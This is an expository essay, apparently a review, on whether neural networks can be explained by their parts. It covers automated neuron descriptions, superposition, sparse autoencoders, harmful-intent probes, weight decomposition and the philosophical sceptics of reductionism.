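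Of the 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 (about 0.33%) had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, compared with 0.718 for directions in the same layer that OpenAI had optimised for a high score. Scores were lower for larger models. A neuron with a low score may still have a simple meaning that GPT-4 missed, and human descriptions were better than GPT-4's at the time.

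The descriptions also cover only what makes a neuron fire. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or add one to a count of sentences, and the same description would fit either case.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8. They had another model, GPT-3.5, list words and phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for passages that made each neuron fire. On average, the neurons fired for 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of what made them fire fit the descriptions. For instance, a neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire for "Thursday" in one sentence but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia.

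They give an example of how a description can be wrong this often and still score well. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only for 2000. OpenAI computed each score from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all mention 2000, so the mistake can show up only if at least one of the random five mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

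Huang and colleagues also trained a readout on groups of neurons with similar descriptions. A measure that combines both kinds of error rose from 0.60 for one neuron to 0.73 for 16, but 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69. This is roughly what one would expect if information about a concept is spread over much of a layer, although a readout that often predicts the concept is present might also score fairly well.

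In their last test, Huang and colleagues checked whether neurons had the causal roles their descriptions suggested. For example, a model might have to complete "The year after 2023 is" after the experimenter replaces one neuron's activation with the value it had for a different year. If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had such roles. The test is demanding, because if a hundred neurons encode the year, the other 99 still encode the old one after the swap. The result is therefore strong evidence against one neuron per concept, but weaker evidence against the idea that each neuron makes a small contribution that can be described.

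Automated descriptions have improved since then. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported that they were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. Their system generated 20 descriptions per neuron and kept the one that best let a simulator predict the neuron's activations. If a neuron has no simple meaning, matching an expert is a weaker result, because the expert can't describe it well either.

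Researchers have also become more doubtful about the scores. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns, since the simulator is itself a model nobody fully understands. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the procedure. It studies sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, but it uses OpenAI's kind of simulation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of structural shortcuts in the scoring data.

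For image networks, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) and *LINE* (2026) replace GPT-4 with a simulator that matches pictures to text. *Beyond Top Activations* computes the correlation over a whole test set of 10,000 inputs, so rare mistakes like the one about 2001 are more likely to show up.

### Small circuits of neurons

By 2025, many researchers who traced circuits in language models had switched from neurons to sparse autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these researchers gave up on neurons too early.

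In each layer of a typical language model, a set of neurons computes activations, and further weights mix these into the layer's output. Earlier comparisons treated the mixed numbers as the neurons, which was part of the problem. Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing. They also used a better way to estimate how much each neuron affects the answer. For a given input, they replaced every nonlinear step in the calculation with a linear one that gives the same result on that input, then worked backwards from the answer to each neuron. They used this simplified model only to choose the neurons, and tested their choices on the original model.

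In the first test, on grammar, Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". Arora and colleagues kept the neurons with the largest estimated effects and set all the others to their average activation. With about 200 neurons kept, the model preferred the right verb nearly as strongly as before. When they instead set only those 200 to their averages, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits made from the mixed outputs needed about 100 times as many units, while circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features were about as small as the neuron circuits.

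They then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they used Choi and colleagues' descriptions to select 23 that seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions.

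This is much better evidence for single neurons than Huang and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, but it doesn't show that each concept has its own neuron. One neuron in the Dallas group has the description "primarily Houston", and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense. Changing the "state" group also didn't alter the model's top prediction. A neuron with a clear role in questions about capitals may also do something unrelated in other texts, which we can't learn by studying the circuit for one task.

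Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically sorts a circuit's neurons into clusters and generates a description for each cluster.

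## Can a distributed concept be separated into parts with meanings of their own?

Most neurons don't have a single meaning, but the patterns they form together may be sums of simpler patterns that each have one. As in the Hopfieldian view, a layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per neuron, or an arrow from zero to that point. Researchers usually use "feature" to mean a direction in this space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions, and a concept's strength is how far the arrow extends along its direction.

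On this view, the activations for a sentence about a French court case might be the sum of an arrow for French, an arrow for law and a few others. A later neuron can detect law by using the coordinates of the law arrow as its weights. Early evidence came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found directions in them for properties such as gender and plurality. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

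### Composition and superposition

Chris Olah, one of the researchers who rebuilt the curve detectors, argues in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023) that people use "distributed" for two different arrangements. He borrows his examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who compared ways that neurons that are either on or off could represent coloured shapes.

Four colours and four shapes make 16 possible objects. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each object. Composition needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle switches on two of them. Superposition, taken to its limit, needs four, because four on-off values form 16 patterns, one for each object.

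The smaller codes limit what later neurons can detect. Under composition, a red circle next to a blue square activates the same four neurons as a blue circle next to a red square. A later neuron also can't fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles and white circles, for the same reason that single letters weren't enough for "wig" and "leg". Under maximal superposition, a later neuron generally can't even fire for all red objects and no others, because the patterns for red objects need not have anything in common.

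Composition and superposition also use the same limited set of patterns, so more of one leaves less room for the other. Ten on-off neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. If features can occur in any combination, n features need 2ⁿ patterns, so ten neurons have room for only ten features. If exactly one feature is present at a time, they have room for 1,024. If at most two features occur at once, n features need 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 patterns, so there is room for 44. A layer can therefore hold more features than neurons only if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

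A compositional code is much easier to understand than one that gives every object an arbitrary pattern. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, there are 1,000 possible objects. The compositional code needs only 30 explanations to cover them, while the arbitrary code needs 1,000. Networks can also mix the two. In another of Thorpe's codes, neurons A and B firing together mean green, and D and E firing together mean square. The directions A+B and D+E each have one meaning, although no single neuron does, because the colours share some neurons and the shapes share others. People who want to separate distributed patterns into meaningful parts hope that real networks use codes like this.

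### Three features in two neurons

The interference that superposition causes is easy to calculate in a toy network designed by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write as:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The list x gives the strength of each feature. The matrix W squeezes these strengths into a smaller number of neurons, and Wᵀ reads them back out. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are three features and two neurons, and b is zero. The three directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane, so the best the network can do is to spread them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

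f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, each active feature lowers the reading of the other two by half its own strength.

| Strengths of the three features | Activations of the two neurons | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
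| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly. When two features are active at strength 1, each is recovered at half strength. A weaker feature can be lost entirely when a stronger one is also active, and when all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and none is recovered.

This tradeoff is more worthwhile when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each is present in half of all inputs, the figure is 57%. Each pair of features can also interfere far less in a larger layer than in the triangle. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

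Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, but it isn't the only possible explanation. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Neurons that compute x + y and x − y respond to both inputs, even though there are only two features and enough neurons to represent each one separately.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of sparse features, it should be possible to work backwards from many recorded activations to the directions. This is what sparse autoencoders are for. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design, in which x is now the list of a layer's activations:

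z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

The encoder E turns the activations x into a much longer list z, with one number for each dictionary entry. Each column of the decoder D is the direction of one entry. Multiplying D by z adds up these directions, each scaled by its number in z, and the result x̂ should be close to the original x. Training also adjusts the constants in the lists e and d. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 entries, or 32 for every dimension of the activations.

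Training minimises the average of:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in z, weighted by λ. The penalty makes most of z zero for any one token. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from thousands of small contributions that mean nothing individually.

The penalty on strength also shrinks the autoencoder's estimates of how strongly features are present. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly the right direction for a feature of strength 1. The loss is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder's estimate is 0.9. The loss can also favour the wrong dictionary. If "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, representing a red triangle as their sum incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry for "red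 triangle" that points along the same sum incurs only √2λ, or about 1.41λ. A large enough dictionary can therefore fill up with combinations that the network itself composes from separate features. Some newer designs fix the number of active entries instead of penalizing their strength, which removes the shrinkage but still favours using one entry over two.

Despite these problems, early work on small models found dictionary entries that respond to DNA sequences or legal language. Researchers soon built dictionaries for much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

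### Is a large enough catalogue a complete description?

Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 34 million entries, and its researchers speculated that there could be orders of magnitude more features to find. Someone who had them all might hope to describe the whole model, and even to make it safe by going through the list and checking each feature. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind calls the assumption behind this plan the strong feature hypothesis. In his 2024 essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, he argues that it combines several claims that need separate evidence:

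- Networks represent many concepts as directions (the weak linear representation hypothesis).
- A layer can hold more of these directions than it has dimensions (superposition).
- Everything a network computes with is such a direction (the strong linear representation hypothesis).
- Each direction has one meaning, which people can understand in isolation (monosemanticity).

Smith thinks there is considerable evidence for the weak hypothesis and has no quarrel with superposition. His doubts are about the other two.

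Monosemanticity has the same difficulty as the toast neuron, since it's just as hard to say whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of breeds. Some variables may also have no meaning in terms of the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter to track the repetitions, but someone who looked only at which inputs raise the counter would struggle to work out what it does. Smith found a related problem in small language models. Several features seemed to signal whether a noun was singular or plural in the sentences he was studying, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested something narrower.

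Adding entries to a dictionary won't necessarily help separate a concept into meaningful parts. If a network combines three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary could list the nine coloured shapes instead of the six properties. At the extreme, it could have one entry for every training example, and reconstruct them all without explaining how the network represents them.

Smith argues against the strong linear hypothesis using Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A spreadsheet represents a price explicitly, in a cell. A network that plays chess might also represent the board explicitly, but it could follow the rule for moving knights without representing that rule anywhere, if many small circuits together produce only legal knight moves. Smith also gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero. If it chooses one move over another because of a search 200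 moves deep, the reasons may not be written down in any single place. But engineers wrote AlphaZero's search procedure, and it runs outside the trained network, so the example shows that tacit knowledge is possible without showing that training creates much of it in language models.

Even after finding an explicit feature, we may still have most of the explaining left to do. If we find an "Arabic" feature, we learn how the network stores the fact that a text is in Arabic, but not whether it worked this out by checking for Arabic letters or by doing something much more complicated with grammar.

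Smith was working on sparse autoencoders when he wrote this, and he didn't conclude that they were useless. An incomplete dictionary is useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but not for guaranteeing that a model has no dangerous goals, because a goal might be missing from the dictionary or might not be a direction at all.

### Days on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) provides direct evidence that some features need more than one direction. It reports that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on one circle and the months of the year as points on another.

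Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees and each day is 360/7, or about 51, degrees further round. A point on a circle has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, 0.62, so that coordinate alone doesn't distinguish them, and other pairs of positions on the circle have the same sine. Together, the two coordinates make calculation easy. To find the day four days after Saturday, the network can turn the point by four steps, which takes it past the end of the week to Wednesday. The researchers found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for such sums.

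This counts against the idea that every feature is a single direction, but the concept can still be explained. The researchers widen the superposition hypothesis so that activations are sums of features that may each have a few dimensions. A dictionary of single directions could still contain seven accurately labeled entries, one for each day. But the labels would leave out the order of the days and how the network adds them, which depend on where the entries lie relative to one another.

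The circle is now in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, partly with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the circle is one continuous quantity, a sentence that mentions both Monday and Wednesday might be represented near Tuesday. If each day has its own spoke, a mixture of the Monday and Wednesday spokes seems more likely. Both pictures are easy to describe, so the dispute is only over which parts the concept has.

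### What dictionaries leave out

Dictionaries never rebuild activations perfectly. The usual measure is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.85 for a fully trained autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, which leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. The score alone doesn't show whether that 15% is noise or contains something the model needs.

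A high score doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations, each made by adding about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four reached an explained variance of about 0.67 while finding almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, closely matched only three of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which strictly limits how many entries can be active for each input, found 99.9% of the true directions.

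When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. This test may be harder than the real task, because random directions overlap about five times as much in 100 dimensions as in Gemma's 2,304. But the result is still a problem for anyone who wants a complete catalogue, because the rare features are the ones they would need a large dictionary to find.

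Nobody knows the true features of real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with deliberately limited ones. Some had directions that were fixed at random values or had to stay close to them, and others had a random encoder. On an automated test of how well descriptions could fit their entries, the limited autoencoders scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. On making targeted edits to the model's knowledge, the limited ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

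These results weaken the case for the tests more than the case for the autoencoders. In the version whose directions had to stay close to their starting values, the cosine between the two only had to be at least 0.8. Up to 36% of each direction's squared length could therefore still come from learning, which leaves a lot of room for adapting to the model. Still, if a mostly random dictionary does about as well on the standard tests as a fully trained one, a good score is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

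### Looking for harmful intent

A more practical test is whether a dictionary contains the concepts people care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well dictionary entries and linear probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe is a single direction that researchers fit to labelled examples so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones.

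Smith and colleagues trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the new prompts used unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The team expected the dictionary to do better on these new prompts because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

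Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, scoring a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The best single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data well. Detectors that used about 20 entries could, but they did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

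Reconstruction error was part of the problem. When the team fitted a linear probe to the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score on the new prompts fell by about 0.05, compared with 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt. So the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct contained some useful information about harmful intent.

The winning probe is itself a direction, so this result isn't evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. But it doesn't prove that the model has a "harmful intent" feature. Olah points out that a linear probe would find "red" in Thorpe's local code, which only has neurons for particular coloured shapes. In the same way, the probe may have mixed together many concepts that predict harm. Smith and colleagues consider this possible, along with several other explanations, including that the model has the concept and the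 dictionary failed to learn it.

The dictionary did help the team notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, because one of the best entries for telling the two kinds of prompt apart responded to question marks. They corrected this before the comparison, so the probe benefited too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could catch such problems about as well. Their dictionary-based probes sometimes did better than ordinary probes on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve results. The researchers don't rule out that dictionaries are useful for other tasks.

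Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as a tool. By December 2025, their team leader, Neel Nanda, had described a broader change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team would stop aiming for a complete understanding of models and would judge its methods by whether they helped with specific safety problems.

### Splitting the weights

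Activations are the results of a network's computation, and the weights are what carries it out. Braun and colleagues therefore suggest taking the weights apart instead. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list θ and look for components, each a list of the same length, that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

A network's parameters can be split into components in endless ways, so attribution-based parameter decomposition adds two requirements. As few components as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input, and each component should be as simple as possible. Without the simplicity requirement, a single component containing the entire network would qualify.

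The triangle network illustrates a good decomposition. Its matrix W has three columns, one for each feature, and each component keeps one column and sets the other two to zero. If only the first feature is present, the first component alone gives the right output, 1, 0, 0. If the first two are present, their components together give 0.5, 0.5, 0, the same mistaken output that the full network gives. In toy networks of this kind, Braun and colleagues' method found one component per feature. It also worked, with small errors, on toy networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, including one that spreads the functions over several layers.

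The method required too much computation to use on language models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a more practical successor, which uses simpler pieces and trains a second network to estimate which pieces matter for each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) develops this further and applies it to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

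Each weight matrix is the sum of many of their pieces. A piece has the form uvᵀ, where u and v are directions, and its output is u scaled by how far the incoming activations point along v. A set of pieces doesn't matter for an input if switching off any combination of them, completely or partly, leaves the model's output unchanged. Suppose one piece raises the probability of "her" and another lowers it equally. Switching off both changes nothing, but switching off only one changes the output, so both matter. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues tried random ones and also used an optimiser to search for the most damaging.

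This rule makes it hard for a decomposition to use a separate piece for every example. If ten overly specific pieces each did the same job for a different sentence, switching the other nine back on would make the combined effect far too strong. Consistent with this, the model's decomposition always used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces when the researchers allowed between half and four times the original number. Transcoders, sparse dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation, instead used more entries whenever more were available.

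By a slightly looser count, the main decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 mattered for a typical token. All the pieces together predicted text almost as well as the original model, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71. Keeping only the pieces that mattered for each token raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Many of the pieces have recognisable functions. One responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another to the word "it". In an automated test of how coherent their functions were, the pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoders. In attention layers, which move information between tokens, most pieces span several attention heads, the units into which engineers divide these layers. This suggests that the network's own parts don't match the divisions its designers chose.

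One prediction shows both the method's appeal and its difficulties. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that were enough to raise this to 0.895. Four of them pass the information that a princess is female on to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. For "The prince lost", they found another six pieces that predict "his". When they ran the princess sentence with the pieces from the prince sentence, the model again predicted "his", which suggests that male pronouns are its default.

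The six pieces don't fully explain the prediction, because they could produce the right answer alone but couldn't counteract the parts of the network that favour other answers. When the optimiser switched some of the other pieces back on in the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A more robust set had 150 pieces, but the optimiser could still lower the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only the main routes through this set. One of the four pieces on the "female" route also responds in unrelated contexts, possibly scientific ones, so splitting the weights hasn't eliminated polysemantic parts either.

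They also edited the model by hand, replacing the output direction of a piece that responds to the start of an emoticon to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same effect and disturbed the rest of the model less. They acknowledge that they picked this case because few pieces seemed to deal with emoticons.

The decomposition is still far from complete. By altering supposedly unimportant pieces, the optimiser could change the model's predictions only moderately with 20 steps of searching, but with 320 steps it could leave them barely resembling the originals. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think the decomposition must resist such changes perfectly, since an optimiser can exploit tiny effects that would never add up in normal use, but they don't know how much resistance is enough. Their diagrams also show how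 strongly one piece influenced another on a particular sentence, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagrams alone.

In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers wrote that the approach was more or less ready for models people care about. That hasn't been demonstrated yet, and even Llama 3.1 8B, which is no longer considered large, has about 120 times as many parameters as their model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes reducing the computation by decomposing only the parts of a network that are used on a chosen set of inputs. This could make it practical to study particular behaviours in larger models, though it wouldn't reveal mechanisms that become active only on other inputs.

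## Do interacting detectors do things that no list of detectors explains?

A list of detectors records what each part of a network responds to, but leaves out how the parts affect one another. Few people on either side think that such a list could explain what a network does. Sceptics go further and doubt that anyone could explain a large network even by adding the interactions to the list. Put together from several writers, their argument is:

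1. The parts of a network change their role with the context.
2. What the network does depends on how its parts interact.
3. The interactions are too many and too irregular to describe.
4. Therefore, the meanings of the parts do not add up to an account of the whole.

### The argument since 1988

In the 1980s, many psychologists took up neural networks as models of the mind. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compared them with older models, which were programs that manipulate symbols. Those programs can perform complicated operations on symbols that mean roughly what words mean, whereas a unit in a network does only a simple calculation. Smolensky reasoned that such simple operations could produce complex thought only if the meanings were complicated instead, so he proposed that concepts have distributed representations.

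One of his examples is a network that turns English verbs into the past tense. A person would describe its task with words such as "go" and "went", but its units stand for fine details of pronunciation, such as a rounded sound between a front sound and a back one. The network represents "go" as a large pattern over these details.

Exact laws then hold only for the units. People can still describe the patterns in terms of concepts, but Smolensky expected any such description to be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compared it to classical mechanics, which approximates what quantum mechanics describes more accurately. He thought a description in terms of concepts could still fit reasonably well when people consciously follow a memorised rule step by step.

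This supports less of the sceptics' argument than it seems to. Smolensky offered a hypothesis and thought a serious test was at least a decade away. He also considered his view a form of reduction, like explaining heat by the motion of molecules. He thought the units and their connections explain the behaviour exactly, and that only the translation into familiar concepts loses accuracy. The comparison with physics doesn't show how much accuracy is lost, and classical mechanics, though approximate, is accurate enough for engineers to design bridges with it.

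*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) used networks of this kind to challenge the everyday notion of a belief. In everyday psychology, beliefs are separate items, so someone can forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else. Two of a person's beliefs can also support the same conclusion when only one of them led the person to it. For example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, we normally assume that there is a fact about which of the two beliefs led him to it.

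To show that a network might work differently, Ramsey and colleagues trained one with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output. It learned to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). All its knowledge is in 73 weights and constants, many of which contribute to every answer. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the extra fact. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's knowledge that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer. They argued that if human memory works the same way, there are no beliefs of the kind that everyday psychology assumes.

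Ramsey and colleagues conceded that the facts in their network might only look mixed together, and that the network might store each one separately in some hidden code. They accepted that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely. Bushnaq and colleagues were looking for something similar when they split a language model's weights into pieces, though they were looking for mechanisms rather than single facts.

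Some critics proposed that the hidden code was in the firings, because each statement produces its own pattern over the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a pattern lasts only while the network processes the statement, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Whatever this means for beliefs, it is a good reason not to look for a network's knowledge in its firings alone. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* instead objects to the last step of the argument. Quantum physics doesn't include tables and chairs as we ordinarily think of them, but it doesn't follow that there are none.

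### Holograms and the weather

In messages from 2022, Remmelt Ellen put more weight on context. He thinks interpretability researchers treat a network like a photograph when it is more like a hologram. A corner cut from a photograph shows one part of the scene, while a piece cut from a hologram shows many structures in the scene, depending on the viewing angle. In his view, circuits and whole sub-networks are polysemantic too.

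Remmelt also compares a network component to the liver. Schoolchildren learn that the liver filters toxins out of the blood. Biology students learn about many other functions, and specialists keep finding more that depend on other organs and what they send to the liver. He concludes that nobody could describe all of these functions, and that a doctor who claimed to understand the liver in every context would be dangerous.

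The hologram is a strange example to use here, because physicists understand holograms very well. The film records how light from the scene interferes with a second beam, and a short equation predicts what any piece will show from any angle. So a part can contribute to many images without being hard to explain. The liver is a better example, because an account of what it does may never be finished. Doctors can still use an unfinished one to explain why a patient has jaundice.

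Several of the other limits Remmelt lists also apply to ordinary software. For instance, different pieces of code can compute the same function, and sometimes the only way to find out whether a program will stop is to run it. Programmers still explain many programs successfully. Remmelt also points out that inspecting a network can't reveal what its outputs will cause in the world. That matters for safety, but a complete explanation of the network wouldn't have to include those effects.

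Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the argument in more familiar scientific terms in a 2025 AI Frontiers essay. They define complex systems as having countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components, and they count today's AI models among them. "Nonlinear" means that the combined effect of two changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of single neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to start from higher-level properties too.

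They add that people often can't explain their own choices. A driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces may be responding to many small influences without being aware of them. If an AI model makes decisions this way, there may be no short chain of reasons to find.

The weather example supports a weaker conclusion than the essay draws from it. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells and use the laws of physics to compute how air, heat and moisture move between them. These cells are larger than molecules, but forecasters still predict the whole from its parts and their interactions. The example is good evidence that researchers need to choose the right parts, and most interpretability researchers already agree that single neurons are usually too small. Researchers need to study language models themselves to learn whether they have suitable larger parts, because calling them complex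 systems doesn't settle that.

### A network that detects "exactly one"

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what a list of detectors leaves out. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its output y should be 1 if exactly one of them is on:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

This function is called "exclusive or" (XOR). The table lists every firing the network can produce, and the last column shows what happens if the weight on h₂ is −1 instead of −2.

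| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output (h₁ − 2h₂) | Output with the changed weight (h₁ − h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first hidden neuron, h₁, fires when at least one input is on, and the second fires only when both are. Neither detects "exactly one", and h₁ fires most strongly when both inputs are on, a case the network has to reject. After the weight change, both neurons respond to the same inputs and keep their labels, but the output now detects "at least one". A list of the two labels fits both networks equally well, so it can't explain what either network does.

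The effect of each input also depends on the other. Turning on x₁ raises the output by 1 when x₂ is off and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is on. The average effect is zero, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that x₁ doesn't matter.

Yet the interaction is easy to describe. h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ cancels the count when both are on. This description covers all four cases and refers only to the parts and their connections, so it is a reductionist explanation.

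A network's behaviour therefore does depend on interactions, so the meanings of the parts alone don't explain the whole. But reductionists can accept this conclusion, just as they can for Hinton and colleagues' "wig" and "leg" network. The argument counts against them only if no one can describe the interactions.

The network that Ramsey and colleagues trained closely resembles this one. Its statements are about dogs, cats and fish. Fur, paws, fleas and legs go with dogs and cats, while scales, fins and gills go with fish. Let x₁ be 1 if the subject is a fish, and let x₂ be 1 if the property goes with dogs and cats. A statement is then true if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. Their values are 1 and 0 for "Fish have fins", 0 and 1 for "Dogs have fur", and 1 and 1 for the false statement "Fish have legs".

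This rule gives the right answer for all 16 training statements. It also matches the network's answers to two statements outside the training set, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). The trained weights may implement a different rule that gives the same answers, and nobody could tell without examining them. Still, the example shows that scattered-looking knowledge is weak evidence about what a network stores. Every weight may contribute to every answer because the network stores one general rule instead of 16 separate facts.

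### What happens when a part is missing

If parts change their role with the context, switching one off should sometimes change what the others do. Researchers have found this in language models and call it self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect (2023)* reports that ablating one attention layer made a later one affect the output much more than before, which partly made up for the loss. The other attention layers hardly changed.

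The effect also appeared in networks trained without dropout, so dropout alone can't explain it. Dropout was a plausible cause because it switches off random units during training, so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them.

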